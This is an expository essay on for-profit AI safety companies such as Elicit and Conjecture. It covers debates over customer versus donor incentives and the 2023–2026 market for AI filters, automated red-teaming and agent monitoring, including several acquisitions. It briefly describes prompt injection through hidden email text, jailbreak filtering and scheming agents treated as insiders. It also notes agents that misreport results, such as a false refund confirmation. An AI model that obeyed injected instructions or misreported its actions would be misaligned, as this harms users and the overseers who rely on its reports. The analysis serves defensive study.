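Stuhlmüller believes frontier developers put little effort into judging whether a model followed a good process, although he said he was speculating. He also said that Anthropic had recently introduced a feature for running structured workflows that had properties similar to Elicit's. Elicit had hoped in 2023 that its ideas would spread in roughly this way, but there is no evidence that it caused this, and developers have their own customers who want agents to finish what they start.

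### Conjecture's plan to keep products and research apart

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 with five employees. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models. Conjecture raised about $10 million that year, mostly from venture capitalists.

Leahy, the chief executive, said in a public question-and-answer thread in 2022 that the founders had wanted roughly $10 million quickly for an unproven team with unusual research ideas. Philanthropic funders, he said, generally made smaller grants with more conditions. Venture capitalists had turned out to care more about progress than early profits, so Conjecture could put off choosing a product. It planned to spend its first months building models and the systems to run them, which the researchers needed anyway. Separate teams would then develop subscription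 software on top of those systems, try out several products and keep the most popular.

Leahy argued that building products would not take people away from safety research, because the product teams could work largely independently of the machine-learning engineers. He also saw no need to build more powerful models than other companies had, since existing AI offered plenty of opportunities. The founders would protect the mission by keeping a large majority of the votes and control of the board. They hoped that within five years they would be able to use a billion dollars to run many small research teams in parallel. Leahy presented the strategy as a response to the funding available, and said that $200 million a year from philanthropists would change it.

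The plan depended on products being easy to build and sell, which Leahy expected because AI was improving so fast. But if a small team could turn existing AI into a useful product within months, so could a competitor, and prices would fall before the product had paid for much research.

### What happened at Conjecture

In an unusually harsh self-assessment eight months after it started, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on aligning AI. For example, its interpretability team had proposed a new way to describe the internal structure of neural networks, but the company considered the method's practical value negligible so far.

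Conjecture had no customers, but it did have prospective donors. It said it had spent a few months putting too much effort into making its research easy for funders to follow, which slowed the work. Fundraising also took up much of its senior staff's time. Donors can therefore distort research in some of the ways people fear customers will. Conjecture concluded that it should have started on products earlier and approached more venture capitalists. It set up a separate product brand, Lemma Labs, and began testing demonstrations with outside users.

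In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, which turned speech into text. Several companies already sold similar services, and OpenAI had released a capable transcription model, Whisper, for free. Conjecture's critics found Verbalize easy to use but thought it was no more powerful than the free models, though they knew of no careful comparison.

In late 2022, Conjecture shifted its research agenda to cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that solve problems through limited, human-like steps. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, who had led some of its best-known work. The new agenda was close to Ought's idea of supervising a process. It was also easier to sell, because a business might well want an AI whose reasoning it could follow.

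In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They claimed that its research was low quality and that it had grown to at least 22 people before finding a promising direction. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, and they saw no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. If Conjecture found a good product, they argued, a competitor could copy it using a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train a more powerful model itself, adding to the race it wanted to slow, or rent one from a frontier developer, which would help fund that developer. The critics wanted an independent board to take voting control if the company became valuable enough.

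Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a hit piece. They said it relied on outdated plans and ignored their current direction, but they agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already acknowledged this in public. They also thought the critics had misunderstood why companies were racing to build superhuman AI. In their view, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind wanted to build it and would have tried even without pressure from investors. That may be true of those companies, but it doesn't show what Conjecture would do if a stronger model threatened its own product.

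One commenter defended Conjecture by arguing that it was making risky bets, most of which would fail before one succeeded, so weak early results proved little. Another asked how funders should judge such a company if they ignored its results. An ordinary start-up could point to sales at this stage, but even excellent sales of Conjecture's product, Verbalize, would not have shown whether its safety research was good. A company whose product only funds its research needs another way to evaluate that research.

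By March 2026 Conjecture was marketing the research itself, which brought it closer to Ought's design. Its homepage, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture*, offered businesses demonstrations of cognitive emulation and promised AI that follows "the same, trusted reasoning processes we do". That month, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI.

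### How far the designs explain the outcomes

Elicit's history is decent evidence that a safety idea can become a better product when customers need what the idea provides. Drug companies wanted to see the steps, and Elicit became better at showing them. Its sales are weak evidence on Ought's more ambitious claim, that process-based training is a realistic alternative for powerful AI, because a contract renewal only shows that a company finds the audit trail useful. Testing that claim would require training two comparable systems, one on steps and one on results, and comparing both their abilities and their tendency to game the checks, which drug companies have little reason to pay for.

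Conjecture's experience suggests that keeping products and research apart protects researchers from customers' demands only once the product makes money. Until then, the company has to develop both at once with investors' money, and neither team learns much from the other. Users of a transcription service, for example, will report misheard names, which doesn't help alignment researchers.

The companies differed in many other ways, though, and some of these could explain the results just as well. Ought spent years developing Elicit as a non-profit before it needed a return, and it had found a group of users with an unusual need. Conjecture's product, Verbalize, competed with free software. A more distinctive product might have given the company's separate research team a secure income. Conjecture was also looking for money in late 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX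 shut down one of the field's largest philanthropic funders.

Leahy may have left Conjecture mainly for reasons other than business. Its founders at first doubted they could do much to coordinate the people building AI, but by November 2022 they had changed their minds and were working on it directly. Leahy later campaigned with ControlAI for a pause in development while still running the company. Someone who believes governments must stop superhuman AI might reasonably leave even a profitable software company to work on that full time.

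Ought could still provide a better test of using a product only to fund research. If its stake in Elicit pays out, Ought will be able to use money that came largely from drug companies to support work chosen without regard to what those companies want.

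## The 2023 proposal for safety companies and the dispute over customer feedback

In December 2023, Eric Ho published *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that served about 10% of the Fortune 500, and left that year because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Like Elicit's founders, he wanted companies to sell the safety work itself where they could, instead of funding it by selling something unrelated. In 2026 people in the field were still arguing over the plan's main difficulty, which is that customers give a company quick and honest feedback that may be about the wrong thing.

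### Ho's ideas for companies

Several of Ho's ideas were ways to check language models. A company could sell software for managing test cases, so that customers would notice when a new version of a model failed at something the old version did well. It could offer red-teaming by subscription, audit models for dangerous abilities and legal compliance, or record everything a model wrote and alert a person when something looked wrong. Ho also expected agents to become useful soon, and suggested a framework that would restrict an agent to a known list of actions at each step. Other ideas included security software, data labelling by experts, and tools for interpretability research. Ho later co-founded a company, Goodfire, to sell interpretability tools.

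Ho acknowledged several difficulties. Some start-ups that monitored AI models had already raised $50 million to $100 million, and established software firms such as Datadog already had the customers. Anyone selling evaluations would compete with non-profits that did them for free. Frontier developers were keen to buy red-teaming, but there were only a few such developers. Ho also expected customers to use monitoring mostly to find mundane faults, though it might also give early warning of a dangerous ability.

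Ho guessed, based on finance and cybersecurity, that risk and compliance would come to account for a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI. That would support some large companies, but Ho gave no calculation, and much of the money would go to matters such as privacy rules that have little to do with catastrophe. His argument therefore depends on his belief that companies that started with customers' short-term worries would be well placed to tackle long-term risks later. Most of the dispute is about whether that belief is correct.

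As a safeguard, Ho proposed that a company should, as far as possible, earn its money in a way consistent with its mission. For example, a company that automates recruiters' phone interviews would have to explain why its system turned a candidate down, partly to show that the system wasn't biased, so it would have a business reason to study interpretability. Ho thought the hard part was finding markets where the company's success depended on safety research. He also recommended forming a public benefit corporation. He advised against more unusual structures because he expected the recent crisis on OpenAI's board to make investors wary of them.

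### Two ways to drift

Marius Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, then a non-profit, and had weighed the same choice. He replied to Ho's post with two examples of how a company with good intentions could go wrong.

In the first case, a company builds a product only to pay for its safety research. Eventually it assigns its best people to the product, because the company can't survive without it. Investors and growth targets put pressure on the company every week to make that choice, while the risk it set out to reduce is distant and abstract. Conjecture had planned to fund its research in roughly this way.

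Hobbhahn's second example was a company that evaluates the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon finds that only a few developers build such models, while many firms would pay well for tests of their own more ordinary applications. A shop, for example, might want to know whether its chatbot describes the refund policy correctly. A company that follows this demand could end up with expertise in testing ordinary applications rather than dangerous models.

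This example is a bigger problem for Ho's rule. The company sells evaluations throughout, so anyone comparing its income with its mission statement would see no conflict, even after it stopped testing the models it was founded to test.

Hobbhahn also feared that founders would find each step easy to rationalise. A founder can nearly always say that a profitable change of plan will help with growth or hiring, and sometimes this is true. But some of the new investors will care only about the product, and some of the new staff will only want to ship it, so turning back gets harder. He thought profitable safety work was possible but difficult. It needed goals that stayed compatible when times were hard, funders who understood the mission, and a team that would push back when the work stopped being relevant to safety. By 2026, Hobbhahn was arguing for selling safety tools.

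Another commenter thought all this assumed that somebody else would pay. The commenter agreed that people would do better research if they could ignore profits, but said there weren't enough grants to go round, and asked whether the alternative was to take a day job and work on alignment at night.

### What customers can teach a company

Lack of money is one reason to sell things. Dave Orr, who had long experience with both non-profits and private companies, gave another in a comment on Kat Woods's post *Should you start a for profit AI safety org*. He wrote that non-profits easily end up doing things that sound good to funders but have no effect on the world, and that they seldom find out because their results are hard to measure and their funding comes once a year. A business learns quickly whether people want what it has made, and can keep changing it until they do. Orr thought this mattered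 less for policy work than for auditing and testing, where success depends largely on someone using the service.

Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026) estimates that a non-profit hears from its donors roughly every 3 to 12 months, whereas a company can hear from its customers within days or even seconds. Donors also have a harder job because they must guess what would be good for other people, perhaps people in the future, while customers only have to notice what they want. Manifund is a non-profit, but most of its income comes from a 5% fee on its donation platform, so it too earns less if people stop finding it useful.

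The fullest argument for having paying customers is in *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026), by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Mawby was building a safety company at the time. Mawby and Landes see revenue as a test of whether anybody wants the work. They argue that a researcher can spend years on a project by persuading grant-makers and colleagues that it matters, and few people notice if it fails. But a company without customers goes bankrupt, and others can learn from that.

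Mawby and Landes also think companies see problems that researchers miss. News of a fault or an attack often stays inside the business that suffered it, so a supplier whose software runs there may be among the first to know. A supplier can also put a safeguard where it is needed. When someone pays by card, the payment passes through the shop's terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank, and each of them can try to stop fraud. A request to an AI application also passes through several companies' software, so frontier developers needn't be the only ones checking it.

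A product also spreads more easily than a research paper. An executive who has never thought about catastrophic risk can still approve a monitor as an ordinary purchase. Governments can then require others to buy it, which is hard to do with a safeguard that exists only in a paper. This argument is similar to Ralston's comparison with cybersecurity, but it adds a point in favour of companies that do modest work now: they may make stricter rules practical later.

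Mawby and Landes estimate that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. One young company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, an amount comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give in a year.

Mawby and Landes accept that the need for revenue can push a company to cut corners, but say research organisations also have distorting incentives. Academics want papers at prestigious conferences, and heads of research groups want bigger groups. Everyone who depends on grants has to please grant-makers, as Conjecture found in 2022.

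### Fast in the wrong direction

Woods, who gives career advice to people interested in AI safety, had told would-be founders in her post that they could start a company but should try a non-profit first. She agreed that donors distort an organisation's work, but argued that they usually want to improve the world too, so they only push the work towards their own view of how to do it. Customers mostly want to improve their own lives and do not mind whether their purchase does anything else. A company may raise far more money and move much faster, she argued, but that is no use if it is heading in the wrong direction. She thought a company was a reasonable choice mainly for founders whose work was expensive and whom the few large funders had already turned down.

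Woods gave Orr much the same answer. A business gets feedback on whether it has solved its customers' immediate problems, but not on whether it has made AI safer. Orr replied that the two can go together. If someone designs an excellent evaluation for detecting whether an AI can act autonomously and no developer adopts it, he argued, the evaluation achieves nothing, and the way to fix that is to learn what developers need. Woods conceded that profit and impact are more closely linked in some businesses than in others. But she said an evaluation could sell well and still have nothing to do with the gravest risks, and the sales would make its designers feel they were making progress.

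An evaluation reduces risk only if somebody uses it and it works on the model that matters. Customers can judge very well whether one gets used, but they are no better placed than anyone else to judge whether it works, especially when the danger is scheming.

One researcher's attempt to sell interpretability suggests that a lack of buyers can prove little. In a comment on *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?*, the researcher described spending three months exploring a business that would explain how customers' models worked. A venture capital firm and the start-up programme Y Combinator both said the ideas weren't far enough along. Some people thought the service would be nice to have, but a chatbot user who gets a bad answer can usually just ask again. The researcher suspected that the ideal customer might not exist "until AI models do something really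 bad".

The investors were probably right that it was too early. The researcher needed 24 days of concentrated work to understand a tiny single-layer model, and commercial models are vastly larger. But nobody involved had any reason to consider whether interpretability might one day expose a deceptive model. A founder who judged the research by the market's response would have dropped it.

Manifund makes a similar distinction. It suggests that founders ask who benefits from the work and whether any of those people can pay. Basic research for publication usually fails this test. Manifund also says that an organisation set up as a watchdog over AI developers probably shouldn't take their money, even though the developers could easily afford to pay.

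### AE Studio's case and the complaint about past companies

AE Studio, a consulting firm that also does alignment research, made its own case for companies in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. It had surveyed alignment researchers, most of whom thought the field was not on track to succeed. It concluded that the field should try many more approaches, including ones that existing organisations considered too expensive or too strange. Investors are used to funding experiments that will probably fail, if the few successes pay well enough.

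AE Studio advised anyone who found the whole alignment problem too big to choose a smaller one and let customers judge the results. It acknowledged in a footnote that relying on customers' opinions adds "a layer of indirection", because the company learns what society believes about a problem, which may differ from the truth. AE Studio thought this drawback was often worth accepting.

The 2023 proposal acknowledged the concern that companies would develop methods that work on current models but fail on more capable ones. It gave three answers: a method can be useful by improving on today's weak plans, further work might make it last, and if it does fail, the failure will convince people more than a theoretical argument would. The last answer is the least reassuring, because somebody has to look for the failure before it matters, and a company has little commercial reason to show that its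 product will stop working. AE Studio itself noted that if AI improved very suddenly, there might not be much time to look.

Others worried that safety companies would speed up AI development. AE Studio thought any such effect would be tiny, since far more people already worked on making AI capable than on making it safe. About 70% of the researchers in its survey disagreed that alignment research should be avoided if it might also advance capabilities. One of the post's co-authors guessed that voluntary restraint slowed AI progress by 5% at most while probably halving progress on safety. If that guess was right, restraint did more harm than good.

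The harshest criticism came from a commenter on *AI Safety Needs Startups*, who wrote that safety companies had a very bad record of keeping to their principles and almost always ended up making things worse. The reply was that there were too few examples to establish a pattern. Anthropic had started out as a safety company and was now advancing AI, but it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) favours companies but gives OpenAI as the critics' main example, because it began as a non-profit and later lost many of its safety researchers.

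The reply seems right about the numbers, and the critics' examples have another weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both train frontier models, so they had to build more powerful systems to stay in business. Companies that sell monitors don't have to do this, and neither does Elicit, which has so far drifted only mildly. But a small company that quietly gave up its safety aims to sell ordinary software would probably never come up in this debate, so the true rate of drift could be higher than the known cases suggest.

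More boldly, Mawby and Landes argue that drift is often good because the original mission was a bad idea. This is sometimes true. If every hospital rejects a tool for checking AI diagnoses because doctors can't understand its warnings, the company should change the tool. But research on scheming would lack buyers however serious the danger, so giving up that mission could be a mistake.

Ordinary business problems can also change a company's direction. One commenter on AE Studio's post had seen several companies fail because the founders' personal goals, a business plan they meant to work out later, and their duties to investors did not fit together, so the commenter recommended public benefit corporations. Manifund agrees that this structure gives directors some protection from investors, but sees little in the law that would make directors put the public benefit first.

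The same commenter pointed out that founders and investors face different risks. An investor with fifty start-ups can be happy if two succeed, but a founder has only one, and may take the same risks as investors without having other companies to fall back on. In reply, AE Studio suggested that safety founders could hold small stakes in each other's companies.

Another participant in the discussion expected that people would usually make money from an alignment company by selling it to a frontier developer that needed its staff and ideas. That would give the company a reason to keep its best discoveries secret. Mawby and Landes answer this kind of objection by citing Volvo, which gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt. But a start-up with only its research to sell would find it much harder to give that research away than Volvo, which also made cars.

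### A simple model of speed and direction

Woods's distinction between speed and direction fits into a short formula. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers that go into it:

progress = speed × cos(angle)

The angle is between the direction an organisation's funders or customers reward and the direction that reduces risk. If the two directions are the same, the cosine is 1 and all the work goes towards reducing risk. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the work has no effect on the risk. If the angle is wider than that, the cosine is negative and the work increases the risk.

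For example, a non-profit with a speed of 1 and a cosine of 0.9 makes 0.9 units of progress. A company with a speed of 4 makes the same progress with a cosine of 0.225 (4 × 0.225 = 0.9). The non-profit is about 26 degrees off course, and the company is about 77 degrees off.

Suppose, for example, that customers pay only for fixing everyday faults, and that an hour's research on hidden dangers would reduce risk 4.3 times as much as an hour spent on those faults. A company that does only what its customers pay for then has a cosine of about 0.225. It does four times as much work as the non-profit, but each hour is about a quarter as useful, so the two break even. This is better for Orr's side than one might expect, because a fast company can do some good even when its work is badly directed.

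The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the need to please grant-makers cuts the non-profit's cosine to 0.5, the company needs a cosine of only 0.125. If donations become plentiful and the non-profit's speed doubles, the company needs 0.45. The second case could happen, because Manifund expects funding for AI safety to grow a hundredfold, although it doubts that the number of good grant-makers can keep up.

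People in the dispute rarely gave figures, but a sceptic commenting on *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?* came close. The commenter thought that the profitable parts of alignment were not the ones that most needed more people, and that someone able to work directly on what it would take to build friendly AI should do so, even if they would be three times as productive starting a business. In the formula, this puts the cosine for a typical business at about a third or less. The commenter was much keener on AI auditing and on advising governments, which suggests that the choice of product matters more than the choice between a company and a non-profit.

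If the cosine is negative, the company does harm. At −0.1 it makes −0.4 units of progress, and every advantage that Mawby and Landes list, from venture capital to wide distribution, increases the damage. Woods thought that starting a safety company would most likely increase the danger slightly, whereas most non-profits achieved nothing. She gave no examples, but a commenter on *AI Safety Needs Startups* described how it might happen. AI's frequent mistakes make people cautious about using it, so a company that removes the mistakes also makes people less cautious. The reply was that money and national rivalry drive the race to build AI, and that fewer visible mistakes would change little.

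Both views could be partly right. A firm may well buy a monitor so that it can give its agents more to do. Whether that raises or lowers overall risk depends on how much more the agents do and whether the monitor catches serious failures as well as common ones.

The shape of the cosine also helps to explain Hobbhahn's worry about rationalising. Suppose a company with a speed of 4 starts out pointing exactly the right way and turns by 10 degrees each year. The first turn reduces its progress from 4 to 3.94, which is too little to notice. The turn from 70 to 80 degrees halves it, from 1.37 to 0.69, and two more turns make it negative. Founders who judge each turn by how much progress it loses immediately will approve all the early ones, and by the time the losses are large, the staff and investors may no longer want to go back.

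### Work that is hard to measure

Economists have studied a similar problem inside firms. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes an employer who can't measure a worker's real contribution and pays a bonus on something measurable instead. How large the bonus should be depends on the cosine of the angle between the actions that raise the measure and the actions the employer values. If the measure is poorly aligned, the employer should offer only a small bonus, which will draw little effort, most of it misdirected. The gain from paying the bonus is therefore proportional to the square of the cosine. A measure with a cosine of 0.225 yields about 5% of the gain from a perfectly aligned one.

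Gibbons's result is much more pessimistic than the speed formula because it counts effort as a cost, whereas the formula treats the company's extra speed as free. Venture capital isn't free to society, since the people it pays could be doing something else. The result also suggests that a founder who suspects customers reward the wrong things can try to depend on them less, by keeping costs low and raising less money from investors who expect rapid growth.

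Gibbons warns against judging a measure by how closely it tracks what the employer wants. For related reasons, Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a measure. A company's earnings and share price both rise in a boom, yet a manager paid on this year's earnings may neglect the long-term projects that the share price reflects. Sales of AI safety tools and serious safety research might likewise both increase after a frightening accident, but that wouldn't show that a company chasing sales was reducing the risk from AI.

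In Gibbons's version, a worker can do more of one task without doing less of another. Small companies can rarely do this. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers the case where tasks compete for the same person's attention. Its best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

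They proved an extreme version with the example of a builder remodelling a house. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it however the owner asks. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and a job done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops taking care. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the owner wants the job finished on time.

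A customer's renewal works rather like the bonus, and a grant is closer to the fixed fee. A safety company's engineers can see which fixes won a contract, but nobody can measure whether their other research made a future disaster less likely. The comparison isn't exact, because a homeowner can choose not to offer a bonus, but a company can't ask its customers to stop caring about results. The company's founders presumably also care about the research for its own sake.

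Holmstrom and Milgrom found an exception when work on one task makes the other easier. A reward for the measurable task can then help both. A teacher whose grammar lessons also made essay writing easier to teach might do more of each. Ho's rule amounts to looking for businesses where one task helps the other in this way. Orr's evaluation was meant as an example, since a team that learns how developers work can also design better tests for them. Elicit had found such a business when drug companies paid for the record of steps that Ought's research was about. Hobbhahn's second company lost this benefit when it moved to customers whose models posed no serious danger.

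When tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving the measurable ones to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first person. Conjecture's separate product and research teams followed the same principle. But someone still has to decide how many people each team gets, and that decision went wrong in Hobbhahn's first example.

In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) modelled a manager who has to make that kind of decision and knows more than the owners do. They found that owners can do best by hiring someone who cares about the poorly measured goal even more than they do. The owners can then strongly reward the measurable goal, such as profit, and rely on the manager's convictions to protect the other. This gives some theoretical support to Hobbhahn's advice to build a team that pulls back towards safety.

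It works only if the owners want both goals, as they do in the model. Investors who cared only about returns would have no reason to appoint such a manager, and could replace one if they controlled the board. A founder who hopes to rely on the team's convictions therefore first needs investors who want both goals.

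## What businesses bought: filters, attack testing and monitoring services, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2026, businesses could buy the red-teaming and monitoring services that Eric Ho had proposed in 2023, as well as filters that block bad messages to or from a model. Larger technology firms had agreed to buy at least six of the start-ups that made such tools. These firms evidently expected customers to pay for AI security, but the deals are weaker evidence of how much customers were already paying.

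### Filters

A filter checks the messages that pass between a model and its users. In a bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, the filter checks each customer's message before it reaches the model. If the message looks like a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's safety training, the filter can reject it. The filter also checks the model's replies, perhaps for another customer's account number. Depending on the bank's settings, it might block the reply, blank out the number or only log the problem.

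Prompt injection is harder to catch. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while it works. For example, an email might contain instructions to forward a customer's file, written in white text on a white background. The user has asked for nothing wrong, so a filter has to check the documents and web pages the model reads as well as the user's messages.

Companies also want to stop leaks that involve no attacker, such as an employee pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot. Cisco's AI Defense shows security teams which AI applications staff are using and restricts the unapproved ones. It also applies the same controls to models from different developers, which is useful to firms that don't want to rely on each developer's own safeguards. Compliance is another selling point. CalypsoAI, a filter company based in Dublin, offered help with the European Union's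 AI Act as well as protection from leaks and attacks, according to Converge Digest's *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI for $180M, Expands Into AI Security Guardrails* (2025).

### Automated attacks

Testing a chatbot with handwritten attacks is slow, and the results go out of date whenever the company changes its model or instructions. An automated red-teaming service sends the chatbot many known attacks, and often a second language model rewrites the ones that fail and tries again. Software then grades the answers, and the customer gets a list of the attacks that worked, which it can run again after a fix. *F5 To Buy CalypsoAI In $180 Million Deal* (Chowdhry, 2025) reported that CalypsoAI tested its customers' systems with thousands of simulated attacks each month.

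Lakera, which had a research hub in Zurich, sold Lakera Red, which tested a system before launch, and Lakera Guard, which filtered the system's messages afterwards. The company also ran Gandalf, an attack-generating system that had produced more than 80 million attack patterns, according to CyberScoop. Customers of such a company benefit from each other, because it can add an attack that works against one of them to the tests and filters for all the rest.

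Promptfoo, another testing tool, grew out of ordinary product work at Discord, where its co-founder Ian Webster led a team deploying language models to 200 million users. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Webster found existing security scanners, built for older software, unsuitable for this work. Mawby and Landes had this sort of history in mind when they argued that companies notice problems researchers miss.

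### Monitoring agents at work

Ordinary software often produces an error message when it fails. Zubin Koticha, chief executive of the monitoring company Raindrop, said that a failing agent "does the wrong thing convincingly at scale until someone happens to notice". For example, an agent that refunds the wrong customer may produce a polite note saying that the refund has gone through.

Raindrop's software reads traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent received, wrote and did. *Raindrop hits $50m in funding to catch AI agents failing in production* (Dina, 2026) describes how the software looks for invented answers, misused tools and changes in behaviour after a model upgrade. Engineers can then see when a problem started and which users it affected. In September 2026, Raindrop launched an early version of Simulations. Before a company changes its agent, Simulations replays real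 past traffic through the new version and searches the results for anything odd. Raindrop argues that tests written in advance mostly catch failures the team has already thought of.

Finding a fault afterwards does not prevent damage such as the loss of a company's database. Blocking agents whenever they do something doubtful prevents more damage, but it slows the work that companies bought them to do. Pretxt, which launched in November 2026, tries to avoid both problems by checking each action against the customer's rules and correcting the agent as it works. Many monitors use a second language model as a judge, which Pretxt's founders considered slow, expensive and too dependent on guesswork. Wheatley (2026), in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, reports the company's claim that its own rule-checking software is up to 60 times faster.

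A tool like this might have saved PocketOS, but it can enforce only the rules that somebody has thought to write. Raindrop's search for odd behaviour can find failures nobody expected, but some users may already have suffered from them by then. A company with many agents might reasonably want both, provided false alarms are rare enough that its engineers keep checking the alerts.

Some companies first need to find their agents, because one department may build an agent for customer service while another automates its paperwork, and outside suppliers add more. NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company, sells a single system to track them all. Dina (2026) points out in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* that most security teams can't say how many agents are running or what each one may do.

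### Six purchases

Four of the six buyers disclosed a price: Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, F5 and Check Point (2026). These four and Cisco sell security products. The sixth buyer, OpenAI, is the only frontier developer.

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | $634.5 million |
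| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Completed September 2025 | About $180 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Completed September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed late 2025 | About $190 million in net cash |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed |

Early press estimates were much higher. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) repeated an estimate of $250 million to $300 million for Prompt Security, and Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* put Lakera's price at $300 million. Such estimates may include payments to keep staff, which companies often report separately. Palo Alto Networks, for example, issued $106.5 million in share awards to Protect AI's staff but counted only $27.1 million as part of the price.

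Most of the products continued under new names. F5 (2025) turned CalypsoAI's technology into F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team. Palo Alto Networks added Protect AI's tools to a larger product, Prisma AIRS, and Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became a vice president for that product, according to DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI*. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's free version.

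Some of the research teams also joined the companies that bought their start-ups. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) notes that Cisco had invested in Robust Intelligence before buying it. Cisco later made the start-up's work central to AI Defense and to a research group called Foundation AI. Check Point made Lakera's Zurich office its global research centre for AI security. But these teams now work for companies that sell security products, so they have a strong reason to study attacks on customers and little commercial reason to study scheming.

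Judging by their products, most of these start-ups had set out to protect business software, so it would be a stretch to call this mission drift. They are better evidence of what a safety company can sell than of what happens to one that started with a different goal.

The buyers have since turned to companies that secure AI agents. In February 2026 Check Point announced the purchase of Cyata, which finds the agents inside a company and helps to control them. Palo Alto Networks bought Koi, which secures agents and the tools they connect to. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Koi, adds AI agent endpoint security* quotes Palo Alto's product chief calling agents and their tools "the ultimate insiders".

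In security, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access and might misuse it. Companies guard against insiders by limiting what each person can reach and requiring approval for dangerous actions. These precautions work whether the insider is careless, dishonest or under someone else's control, so they should also work fairly well on an AI agent with aims of its own. When Palo Alto Networks bought Koi, however, it mainly described attacks by outsiders, such as getting past login checks or impersonating an agent. A company that prepares only for those attacks may give its own agents more access than it would give an employee it didn't fully trust.

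### Sales and investments

The price of a start-up reflects what its buyer hopes to earn, which may have little to do with what customers have paid so far. For example, Palo Alto Networks' accounts valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million and recorded another $515.8 million as goodwill, the part of a price that identifiable assets don't account for. The company attributed the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's staff and the benefits of combining the two companies' products. It listed no separate value for customer relationships.

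The year before, Palo Alto Networks had bought part of IBM's QRadar security business, valuing the customer relationships at $464 million and the technology at only $12 million. Protect AI may well have had paying customers, and the valuation was preliminary, but Palo Alto Networks doesn't seem to have bought the company for its existing contracts.

CalypsoAI's sales were probably modest too. F5 told investors that the purchase would be immaterial to its revenue, but F5 was bringing in about $3 billion a year, so CalypsoAI could still have had millions of dollars in sales. F5 paid more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). Venture investors can therefore profit from a safety tool before many customers have paid for it.

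User counts don't reliably show how many companies paid for these tools either. OpenAI said that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies, or more than 125, trusted Promptfoo's tools, whereas The Next Web gave a figure of 30 or more. The two may have been counting different things. Promptfoo also has a free version, so a company might count as a user without paying if one engineer downloaded it.

The same caution applies to the money invested in agent monitoring in 2026. Raindrop raised $35 million in September (Metinko, 2026, *Raindrop raises $35M to monitor agents*), bringing its total to $50 million. NeuralTrust raised $20 million and Pretxt $5 million. Raindrop does name some customers, including the software companies Vercel, Framer and Clay. But Vercel's venture fund also invested in Raindrop, so Vercel has more than one reason to support the product.

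The acquisitions can't be used to test Ho's guess that risk and compliance would eventually take a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI, because Ho was talking about what customers would spend each year and these prices are what buyers paid for whole companies. For scale, the four disclosed prices add up to about $1.2 billion, or 0.6% of the $190 billion that Mawby and Landes estimated venture investors put into AI in 2025. The forecast may also be getting harder to check. When a security firm sells an AI filter as part of a larger package, outsiders can't easily tell how much the customer would have paid for the filter alone.

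AI deals were also a small share of security mergers and acquisitions. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

### Problems that better models solve anyway

A company that sells protection from an AI model's faults has to worry that the next model won't have them. This also matters for safety research, because faults that disappear as models improve need less special work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which safety problems disappear this way.

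They collected results for 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models. They first combined each model's results on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, into a single score, weighting the results to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

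| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability, chat models |
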